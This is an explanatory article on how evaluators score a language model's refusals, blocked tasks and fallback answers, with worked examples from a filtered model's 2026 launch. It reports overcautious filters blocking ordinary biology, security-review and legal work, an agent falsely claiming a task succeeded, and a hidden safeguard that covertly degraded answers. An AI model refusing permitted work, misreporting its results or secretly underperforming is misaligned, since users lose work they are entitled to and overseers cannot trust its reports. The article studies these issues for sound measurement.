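# Should a model's refusals and failed tasks be logged as data or retried with reworded prompts?

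## What counts as a refusal or a failure, and what can an evaluator do with one?

Developers, researchers and public bodies test language models by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the output. Sometimes there is no output that can be scored, because the model declines, hedges, returns text in the wrong format or stops halfway, or because the software around it crashes. The evaluator then has to choose what to record, and that choice changes what the final score measures.

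In June 2026 an anonymous tester gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a high-school biology question from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions on school and university subjects. The question asked which change to a strand of messenger RNA, just after the point where protein-building starts, would probably do the most damage, and the prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of the right option. A safety filter stopped the request, and the tester's software received an error message about a possible breach of the usage policy. The tester's write-up, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, records the same outcome for all 15 high-school biology questions in the sample and for 43 of the 120 questions overall. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 through the same software.

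The tester could score the RNA question zero, like a wrong letter, or put it in a category separate from "right" and "wrong". They could also drop the question and compute the score from the rest, or fill in a value, such as the quarter of a point that a blind guess among four options would earn on average. Or they could try again with the same prompt (an identical retry), with a prompt changed because the first outcome was unwanted (a reworded retry), or with a second model that answers in place of the first (a fallback).

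Several professional testers handled Fable 5's refusals differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer as a fallback when Fable 5 refused, and published a score that included the fallback's answers. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores, one with the fallback's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the evaluators reported one result for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and another that included the tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in.

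*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, reports refusals as a separate rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 0.44% of the open-ended questions overall, but 2% of those in Zulu. *GYROval* (2026), which measures models' cultural values by having them choose between options A and B, excludes refusals and unreadable replies from its main analysis. It then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that question, to check whether the result holds.

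A refusal can even earn full marks. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) marked refusals as correct on a disinformation task but filtered them out of its three other datasets. Scoring software can also credit refusals by accident. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, describes a scorer that can reward a model for declining when the exact wording of the right answer does not appear in the material the model retrieved. This makes sense for trick questions with no answer but inflates the score on ordinary questions, so the paper defines a corrected version that gives refusals on ordinary questions zero.

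Resending an identical prompt takes little effort, but it seldom helps against a safety filter. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the same model will usually refuse again. Sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* suggests rephrasing instead. This is sensible advice for app developers, whose users want an answer, but an evaluator who follows it is asking the model a different question from the one in the test.

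### The ways an attempt can end

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation. An *attempt* is one run of a model on one item, from prompt to final output. Output varies between runs, so evaluators often make several attempts at each item. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and records what it does. The *counting rule* determines how attempts without a scorable answer affect the score. Terms vary between publications; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, uses "task" for an item and "trial" for an attempt.

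A *non-answer* is any attempt that leaves nothing to score. A wrong multiple-choice answer is a failure but not a non-answer. An attempt where the model gives up is a non-answer unless it leaves work that a grader can check.

| How the attempt ends | Example | Where the cause may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the model's own words | The model replies that it can't help with that request | The model's training |
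| Classifier refusal | A separate safety filter blocks the RNA question | A filter that the provider can adjust |
| "I don't know" | The model picks the "?" that the prompt offers for unsure cases | Missing knowledge, or caution |
| Neutral reply to a forced choice | Told to pick "agree" or "disagree", the model writes that both views have merit | The model's training, or a badly posed choice |
| Partial compliance | The model declines to advise on a drug dose, then gives the usual range | Caution on top of real ability |
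| Malformed output | The prompt asks for a number from 1 to 5 and the reply is empty | Poor instruction-following, or a confusing prompt |
| Giving up | A coding agent stops after three tries and reports that it could not fix the bug | Limited ability, or limited persistence |
| Wrong result | The model answers C and the key has B | Limited ability, or a faulty key |
| Crash or timeout | The server returns an error, or time runs out | The harness, the server or the time limit |

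In practice, much of the trouble comes from telling these rows apart, starting with whether the model or a filter refused. The distinction matters because a provider can change the filter at any time without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that a retrained filter cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. A June score on the RNA question reflects the old filter, and the question may well get through today.

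A filter can also act after the model has started responding. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal can arrive partway through the output, in which case developers should discard the fragment. LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, saw this often in 10,552 attempts by a later model, Fable 5.1. On its biosecurity items, most refusals came almost at once. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun to analyse the data, and the median attempt of that kind had already run four commands. Refusal rates also varied with the harness. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. But on the benchmarks outside biosecurity, Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. A refusal rate therefore describes a combination of model, filter and harness, and it would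 be a mistake to report it as a trait of the model alone.

The same word can also cover different events. Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Integrating Social Determinant of Health Data*, asked nine openly available models to sort public-health variables into five categories and let them reply "?" when unsure. The paper calls a "?" a "refusal", but it falls under "I don't know" in the table above because the model had not declined the task. The paper calls malformed output "non-response", and such output may be poor evidence of ability. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, produced nothing usable in 13 of 14 set-ups. Without the examples, malformed output never exceeded about 13% of its replies. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones follow formats far better, but a prompt change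 meant to help can still make the output unusable.

Partial compliance is hard to record with a yes-or-no label. *HealMed* records a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so a reluctant partial answer counts as an answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that the accompanying image cannot settle, gives each reply one main label and adds a separate flag if the reply contains both refusal language and a real attempt. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a second model rate each reply on a scale from 0 for a complete refusal, through 50 for a heavily hedged or indirect answer, to 100 for a direct one. The flag and the scale both keep information that a single refusal label would lose.

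Two further cases can look like ordinary answers. In the first, an agent reports success without having achieved it. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, which an evaluator can verify by checking whether the reservation exists in the database. In the second, someone has weakened the answer on purpose. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, hidden from users, that reduced the quality of its help with cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after an outcry from researchers. While the safeguard was hidden, an evaluator could not have distinguished a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, and would have logged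 it as a wrong result.

### How evaluators detect refusals

An evaluation with thousands of items produces too many replies for a person to read, so software has to identify the refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing the safety of AI applications, lists three approaches for written replies: searching for stock phrases, running a small classifier trained to spot refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge. Some providers' responses also include a code that marks a block by the safety filter.

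Phrase matching is the oldest and cheapest way to detect refusals. The software flags any reply that contains a string such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Its usual fault is to miss refusals worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on a sample of 200 responses from 32 models. People found 94 refusals. The list caught 53 and missed 41, mostly replies that declined indirectly, and it wrongly flagged about 4 others. It would therefore have put the refusal rate at 28.5% instead of 47%.

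Phrase lists can also count ordinary answers as refusals. The list in the study of warm and empathetic models includes "i do not have", which would also match a medical answer quoting a patient who says "I do not have a fever". A match can even depend on whether an apostrophe is straight or curly.

The order in which a rule checks for phrases matters as much as the phrases themselves. Fensore and colleagues had their software look first for the word "unable", which it counted as a refusal, and then for the name of one of the five categories, which it counted as an answer. They print a reply from a Llama 2 model that expresses uncertainty, names two categories that might fit, and then requests more information. The reply never uses the word "unable", so under the rule as they describe it, the software would count it as an answer.

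Judge models handle indirect wording better than phrase matching does. In the check on 200 responses, a model trained to detect refusals found 87 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 other replies, giving a refusal rate of 50% against the true 47%. It agreed with the human consensus about as well as the human labellers agreed with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a different judge matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. That sample was hard, mixing unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe. The paper prints examples on which the human labellers split and describes them as ambiguous partial compliance. A better judge cannot resolve those cases, because the labellers who set the standard disagree about them.

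The number of refusals counted also depends on how the evaluator sets up the judge. PyRIT's *Refusal Scorer*, part of a toolkit for attacking AI systems in order to test them, gives an example in which the task is a request for instructions to make a petrol bomb and the reply is a remark about the ice cream on sale in Nashville. The judge labels the reply a refusal when it is shown the task, because the reply is off topic, but not when it sees the reply alone. A reply that agrees to help but asks for more details does not count as a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked the judge twice about each reply and treated it as a refusal if either verdict was yes, which catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms. The study then removed every flagged reply, so each false alarm meant losing a usable one.

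The provider's code identifies only classifier refusals. When a filter blocks a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the response has the stop reason "refusal" and often a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal written by the model itself comes back as ordinary text with an ordinary stop reason, so an evaluator who counts only the codes will miss it.

Even the coded refusals are easy to overlook. Anthropic's interface returns them as successful responses, so a monitor that watches for errors misses them, and batch results mark them "succeeded". The anonymous tester had the opposite problem because Claude Code turned the same kind of block into a hard error, which a carelessly written harness would have recorded as a crash.

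### What is the evaluation asking?

The right way to treat the RNA question depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Evaluators try to learn at least three things: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its users receive.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from the philosophical literature: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". We can use this definition without settling whether a model tries in the human sense. It separates competence, or having an ability, from performance, or showing it on a given occasion. A refusal is a failure of performance that doesn't establish whether the model has the competence. The blocked RNA question gives no evidence on whether Fable 5 knows the answer, so it is missing data in a measurement of ability, and scoring it as ignorance would be an error.

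Propensity is what a model tends to do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts it with capability in much these terms. A refusal is a valid observation of propensity. If a researcher wants to know how often a model refuses harmless medical questions, each refusal is a data point, and the researcher loses it by replacing it with the answer to a reworded prompt.

A model's tendencies can also make it fail a task that is well within its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as requiring a tendency to fall within a certain range. Its example is risk aversion, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If a task's range runs from −3 to 1, a model at either limit succeeds about half the time, because it takes reckless chances at −3 and is slightly too cautious to act at 1. Between the limits, success becomes nearly certain. A low score caused by too much or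 too little risk aversion looks like weak ability.

*What do users receive?* People who pay for a model get it together with its filters, any fallback, and the app around them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should now report how this combination performs alongside peak performance. A student who sent the RNA question to Fable 5 in June through an interface without a fallback received no answer, and zero is a fair score for that. With a fallback switched on, the student received an answer from Opus 4.8. A blended score correctly describes that experience, though it no longer describes Fable 5. In Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), only a classifier refusal triggers the fallback, so refusals in the model's own words stay in a blended score unchanged.

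So one blocked item is missing data, an observation or a failure of service, depending on the question. As an observation, this one concerns Anthropic's safeguards and not Fable 5's own inclinations, because a filter stopped the request. *HealMed* makes a similar point about its refusal rates, which may reflect providers' policies as well as model behaviour and should not be read solely as differences in capability.

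### Record the refusal, or work past it?

Researchers who study behaviour tend to treat a refusal as an outcome like any other. An evaluator who rewords a prompt until the model complies is reporting on prompts selected for compliance. Discarding refusals can also bias the results, because an audit that scores only answered questions cannot detect whether a model refuses questions about some groups more than others. Kashif, Sadek and Gunes (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, note that audits for social bias often discard refusals before scoring and rarely examine that step as a measurement decision. They ran seven bias-measuring instruments on two sets of 360 responses each, and none detected the disparity in the refusals themselves. In LatchBio's results, Fable 5.1 almost always refused items on dangerous pathogens and never refused those on model organisms such as zebrafish, so the items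 it answered were not a representative sample of the test.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, says evaluators can exclude refused or malformed responses, fill in a value, retry, or code them as a category, and warns that the choice can substantially affect results and is easy to "optimize" after the fact. Because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, a researcher can try several ways of handling these responses, keep the one with the most striking result, and leave the others out of the paper. Vaccaro recommends publicly committing to a rule before collecting any data.

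People who test models for dangerous abilities have a different concern. A model might be able to help build a weapon but refuse during the test. An evaluator who only logs the refusal doesn't learn whether the model could have helped, and may certify as harmless a model whose refusals someone else will find a way around. METR (2024), an organisation that measures the autonomous abilities of AI systems, therefore tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model they have, look at how it fails, and sort the failures. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit of capability, while "real" ones have no obvious fix. Bringing out a model's best performance in this way is called *elicitation*. Investigating failures is also useful in less dangerous cases. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, when a leading model fails an item on every one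 of many attempts, the item itself is usually broken. Logging those failures without checking the item would record a mistake in the test as a lack of skill.

METR warns that evaluators will overestimate the model if they write off real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss fixable ones. Sorting the failures also takes a lot of labour.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mostly ask different questions. Behavioural researchers ask what a model tends to do, while capability testers ask what it can do. They still disagree about how much discretion an evaluator should have. In METR's procedure, the evaluator looks at the failures first and then decides which of them to fix, and Vaccaro wants to constrain decisions made with the results in view. A partial compromise is possible. Vaccaro's template allows a study to change course between stages if the conditions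 for doing so are written down beforehand, and a capability tester could likewise define in advance which failures count as spurious. That is easy for a server crash, but when a model stops halfway through a task and reports that it cannot go on, the evaluator may not know, even afterwards, whether it was unable or unwilling to continue.

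## How much does the counting rule change a model's score?

Suppose Model A answers 150 items on a 200-item test, 120 of them correctly, and refuses the other 50. The evaluator gives the refused items to a fallback, which gets 30 right. The refusal rate is 25%. The score is 80% if only the items Model A answered count, 60% if refusals count as wrong, and 75% if the fallback's answers replace the refusals.

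| Measure | Formula | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | refused items ÷ all items | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% |
| Strict score | model's correct answers ÷ all items | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
| Answered-only score | model's correct answers ÷ items it answered | 120 ÷ 150 = 80% |
| Blended score | (model's correct answers + fallback's correct answers) ÷ all items | (120 + 30) ÷ 200 = 75% |

The table assumes that refusals are the only non-answers. An evaluator who also has crashes or malformed replies must decide how to classify them before using any of the formulas.

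The strict score equals the answered-only score times the share of items the model answered (80% × 0.75 = 60%). The blended score equals the strict score plus the refusal rate times the fallback's accuracy on the refused items (60% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%). Readers can often use these formulas to calculate a number that an evaluator left out.

None of the three scores measures how Model A would have done if it had answered everything. If it had got all 50 refused items wrong, it would have scored 60%, and if it had got them all right, 170 out of 200, or 85%. Using the answered-only score of 80% as an estimate assumes that it would have got 40 of the 50 right, the same rate as on the rest. That assumption is reasonable if the refused items resemble the others, but they often won't, because a safety filter selects items by subject. The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores always equals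 the refusal rate, so a 2% refusal rate hardly matters, but a 25% rate leaves a range that could include most of the scores on a leaderboard.

A second model, Model B, answers all 200 items and gets 146 right, so it scores 73% under every rule. B beats A by 13 points on strict score, but A beats B by 7 points on answered-only score and by 2 on blended score. A would have needed to get at least 27 of the 50 refused items right to beat B without help, and the data don't show whether it could have.

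The answered-only comparison is also flawed because it compares A's score on 150 items with B's score on 200. Suppose the refused items were hard, and B got 21 of those 50 right and 125 of the other 150. On the 150 items that both models answered, B then scores 83% and A 80%, so A appeared to lead only because it skipped the hard items. A model can even raise its answered-only score by refusing more. If A had also declined 20 of the 30 items it got wrong, its answered-only score would have risen from 80% to 92% with no additional correct answers, while its strict score would have stayed at 60%.

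### Fable 5 in June 2026

These rules applied to a real leaderboard when Claude Fable 5 launched. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safety classifiers that detect cybersecurity content, biology and chemistry content, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's outputs.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), what happens after a classifier triggers depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason code unless they have turned on a fallback. The default was therefore the blended service in the apps and the strict one in the API from the first day. Most evaluators used the API, so they had to choose whether to turn on the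 fallback.

In long tasks, the switch can happen partway through an attempt, so Opus 4.8 finishes what Fable 5 began.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch, with access from Anthropic. It turned the fallback on and published blended scores. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Its share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of professional work.

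Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, over seven points more than Opus 4.8 scored by itself. But Opus 4.8 was the fallback for questions Fable 5 refused, and it supplied at most 9 of the 53 points. If it did as well on those questions as on the whole exam, it supplied about 4. Fable 5's strict score would then be near 49%, and its lead over Opus 4.8 would be roughly half the published margin.

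Vals AI encountered more refusals. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA and ranked second with the fallback's answers included. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the drop on GPQA.

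The two GPQA scores also put limits on how often Fable 5 refused. The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the time. The blended run got another 6.8% of questions wrong. If Opus 4.8 gave all of those wrong answers too, the refusal rate was 44.4%, the highest it could be. Fable 5's score on the questions it answered must therefore be between 89% and 100%. Its 94th place reflects how much the filter blocked rather than weakness in science.

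On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the "untouched" tasks, which it completed alone. That was close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted and 22.0% on both groups combined, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The combined figure alone would not show that the diverted tasks lowered the score. The published numbers don't quite agree, however. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 35% of tasks were refused, which would give a weighted average of 21.0%. The published 22.0% would imply that the safeguards diverted only about 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and pass rates over different sets of tasks.

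The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, published no score. It declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

### What Anthropic counted in its own scores

Anthropic's June system card also uses a blended rule. A note under its main results table says that Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8, and that this is why some are slightly lower than Mythos 5's. The difference is tiny for software tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real code, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 80%.

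The effect is larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 probably did as well as Mythos 5 on the remaining attempts, since they share the same weights. If so, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the attempts Opus 4.8 took over, where the success rate would have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's. Over the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points lower than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the kind of task that triggers the safeguard, or it may do worse when it takes over partway through a task. Some of the difference may be chance.

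Anthropic was right not to give a Fable 5 score for ProgramBench. The benchmark requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled file, and the cyber classifiers block that kind of task by policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100%. A strict score would therefore have been zero, an answered-only score would have required dividing by zero, and a blended score would have been the same as Opus 4.8's.

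The card also omits Fable 5 from some rows where a fallback would have mattered. For Humanity's Last Exam, the table lists only Mythos 5. This is not deceptive, because Anthropic labels each score with the version it tested, but readers have to look elsewhere for the public model's results on hard science questions.

### Leaving the refused tasks out

Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing coding agents, used an answered-only rule in its own test, reported in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8* (Fortuin and Fernandez, 2026). It gave both models roughly 940 tasks, with no fallback. Fable 5 refused 26 of them, all of which Opus 4.8 completed. The refused tasks included a request to check a small web application for security holes before its owner put it online, a routine quality check on genetic data, and a literature review on AI in drug discovery. Tessl excluded all 26 and compared the models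 on the other 917. Fable 5 scored 92.9 out of 100 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0.

This is the fairer form of the answered-only rule, since both models are scored on the same tasks, but 26 refusals are enough to change the winner. If each one scores zero, Fable 5 drops to 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those tasks as on the others, it stays at 92.0 and comes out ahead. Fable 5's lead was only 0.9 points, so nine refusals would have been enough to reverse it. Fortuin and Fernandez disclose the exclusion directly under the result and call it the most revealing part of the comparison, but a reader who sees only the table would conclude that Fable 5 is slightly better.

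Leaving refusals out can make more sense when a question has no right answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, asks models to choose between pairs of entities and ranks the entities by how often each wins. It drops refusals and unreadable replies, so neither entity gets a win. Scoring a refusal as a loss for both would be arbitrary. But leaving refusals out means the ranking covers only the choices a model was willing to make, and a model that often declines to choose between certain entities may still appear to have firm views on them.

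### The refusal rate moves with the harness, the tasks and the filter

A change in the refusal rate changes the strict score, even if the model's answers stay just as good. In LatchBio's own tests of Fable 5.1, the widest gap in refusal rates was between 49.3% in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. If the model got 80% of its answers right in both harnesses, its strict score would be 41% in Pi and 67% in Claude Code, a difference of 26 points.

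Testing every model in the same harness doesn't fully solve this. Fable 5.1 refused more in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried, while Opus 5 refused less in Pi outside biosecurity, so either harness puts one of the two models at a disadvantage. An evaluator could test both models in both harnesses and report the range, at roughly twice the cost.

Very high refusal rates make answered-only scores nearly useless. On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's therapeutics benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. If six of those answers had been correct, its answered-only score would have been 86%, its strict score would have been 6%, and its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 6% to 99%. LatchBio wrote that a quantitative comparison with Opus 5 was difficult because the sample had shrunk and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty, and it described individual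 tasks instead of ranking the models.

A model's refusal rate can depend more on the specific tasks than on their general topic. Endor Labs, a software-security company, gave Fable 5 a set of 200 security-related coding tasks and recorded no refusals. Those tasks involved writing safe code, while the security tasks that Fable 5 refused at Tessl involved looking for weaknesses in existing code, so neither result gives a general refusal rate for Fable 5 on security work. Endor Labs did see a record number of timeouts and counted them as failures, which lowered Fable 5's scores. Those scores therefore reflect both the quality of the code and the time the model took to write it.

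A provider can also shift scores by changing the filter. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after launch and restored it in July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor compares its test results from before and after the change. On APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the score fell about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks in connecting software fell only two points, and the score on a separate benchmark of professional-services work stayed flat.

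Many users thought that Anthropic had made the model worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a rerun by another tester, BridgeBench, indicated that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing tasks to Opus 4.8. Mercor also blames the classifier. It infers this from where the score dropped, which is reasonable because requests to trace a fault can look much like requests to find a vulnerability. Plotting the two APEX-SWE scores under the name "Fable 5" would make the model appear to have lost skill when only its surroundings had changed.

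### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives both scores, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It also gives the number of tasks that needed a fallback on two of the benchmarks, which makes it possible to calculate the answered-only scores in the last column.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback help | Strict score | Blended score | Answered-only score |
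|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.69% | 22.90% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.03% | 85.02% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone and 32 of the 195 where a fallback Opus model helped. A publisher could truthfully report 11% by counting every helped attempt as a failure, 23% by counting the helped successes, or 42% by leaving out the helped attempts. The 42% covers only a quarter of the tasks, which may have been the easier ones. If no filter had intervened, Fable 5.1 could have scored anywhere from 11% to 85%. Vals AI uses the 23% figure, which ranks the model tenth of 37, although more than half of the successes behind it came from helped attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fewer than a tenth of the tasks needed help, so the possible range is only 79% to 88% and the choice of rule matters much less.

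The effect is smaller on legal tasks. The score on Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33% when Vals AI counted assisted tasks as failures. Legal questions can apparently trigger safeguards meant for hacking or biology, so evaluators shouldn't assume from a benchmark's subject that it is unaffected.

Artificial Analysis kept its blended rule for Fable 5.1 but changed the unit in which it reports the fallback's share. The fallback served about 8% of tasks in June and about 4% of output tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text, in September. These figures aren't directly comparable because some tasks use far more tokens than others. If a fallback answers 10 science questions with 2,000 tokens each, and the other 90 tasks in a set of 100 are agent tasks that take 20,000 tokens each, the fallback handles 10% of the tasks but produces only about 1% of the tokens. Anthropic's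 launch figure, under 5% of sessions, uses a third unit, and a session can contain many requests. Artificial Analysis now shows the rule on its leaderboard by including "Default Fallback" in the model's name.

Anthropic made its own counting rule stricter between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In its June card, it had credited Fable 5 with the fallback's work. For Fable 5.1, paddo reports from the new card, Anthropic gave a zero to any task on OSWorld or AutomationBench where a safeguard intervened. Both benchmarks test how well a model operates ordinary software. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 technical tasks, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. In a footnote, it attributes the gap to tasks where earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. Paddo treats the 5.1-point difference as the points lost to safeguards, but each score has a standard error of about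 two points, so the true loss could be a good deal smaller or larger.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Requests that its classifiers flag now go to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, though API customers still have to set up the fallback themselves. In early testing across its own products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures reflect the mix of requests in Anthropic's apps, so an evaluator can't use them to work out how many questions on a biology benchmark the new filter will stop. A Fable 5.1 refusal rate is no longer a safe guide either.

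Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that its scores are "with safeguards on unless otherwise noted". This could cover either scoring a blocked task as zero or having a fallback complete it, and Anthropic has used both rules within the past half-year. The safeguards made little difference on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In three other rows, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, the Fable 5.2 column contains a labeled Mythos 5.2 score. The safeguards intervene most in these fields, so the column combines the public model's scores on ordinary work with a restricted model's scores on work that the public model will often refuse.

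### What each score is good for

A strict score suits a buyer who will use the model without a fallback, and a model can't raise it by declining hard questions. But it doesn't distinguish refusals from errors. A model that refuses 40% of items and gets the rest right scores 60%, the same as one that answers everything and gets 40% wrong. The buyer might fix the refusals by applying for access to a less restricted version, but could do little about the errors.

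An answered-only score is useful for judging the quality of the answers a model does give. It should be reported with the refusal rate, and comparisons should use only items that every model answered. Even then, the score applies only to those items. Tessl's 92.9 is good evidence of how Fable 5 performs on the everyday coding tasks it accepts, but it doesn't measure performance on the security reviews the model declined.

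People object to the blended score because it doesn't measure a single model on its own. If a model refused every item, its blended score would equal the fallback's score, so a very cautious model with a strong fallback could rank near the top without answering anything. ProgramBench comes close to this case. The score can also rise when a provider switches to a better fallback, which anyone tracking progress over time would mistake for an improvement in the model.

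Blending in answers from fallback models also affects safety results. According to paddo, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and found that the version with fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A researcher studying the model's own tendencies would draw the wrong conclusion from the combined result.

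Defenders of blended scores reply that the combination is what users receive. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic calls a fallback response "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable" and says that over 95% of sessions involve no fallback. This is a good reply for someone choosing a subscription, because they will never use the model without its filters, and a score that gives zero for a question they would get answered is misleading.

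The reply holds only for users whose settings and work resemble the test. A developer who hasn't turned on the fallback gets refusals. A biologist's experience will look more like the GPQA result, where Opus 4.8 answered around four questions in ten, than like the average session. A biologist who already pays for Opus 4.8 can learn very little from a blended score about whether Fable 5 is worth twice the price, since Opus 4.8 would answer many of their questions under either subscription.

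None of the three scores is enough to judge ability, such as whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. For that, evaluators need to test a version without the safeguards, or at least report a range instead of a single score. In June Anthropic published many scores for such a version, Mythos 5, and let METR and other outside bodies test it. Evaluators without that access could only give a range.

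Most of these problems would shrink if evaluators reported a "hit safeguard %" beside each benchmark score. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, a review of the June launch posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests this addition. With that percentage and the strict and blended scores, a reader can calculate the answered-only score and the full range of what the model might have achieved. Vals AI's entry for SRE Bench includes all three numbers.

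## Why does rewording until the model complies distort the result?

Retrying adds new attempts, whereas a counting rule only determines how finished attempts are scored. An evaluator who retries only after unwanted outcomes will collect more wanted outcomes than the model normally produces.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time on every item, and each attempt is independent of the last. With one attempt per item, the evaluator records a compliance rate of 40%. If the evaluator instead sends the same prompt up to ten times and keeps the first answer, an item goes unanswered only if all ten attempts are refusals. The probability of that is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the recorded compliance rate rises to about 99.4%.

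Retrying the same prompt until the model answers doesn't change the distribution of its answers. If 70% of answers are "agree" on the first attempt, 70% are "agree" on the fourth too. Only the refusals are missing, and a full log would include them, with about 2.5 attempts per item and 60% of attempts ending in refusal. Losing them matters little to a researcher studying the model's opinions, but it removes the whole result for one studying its refusal rate.

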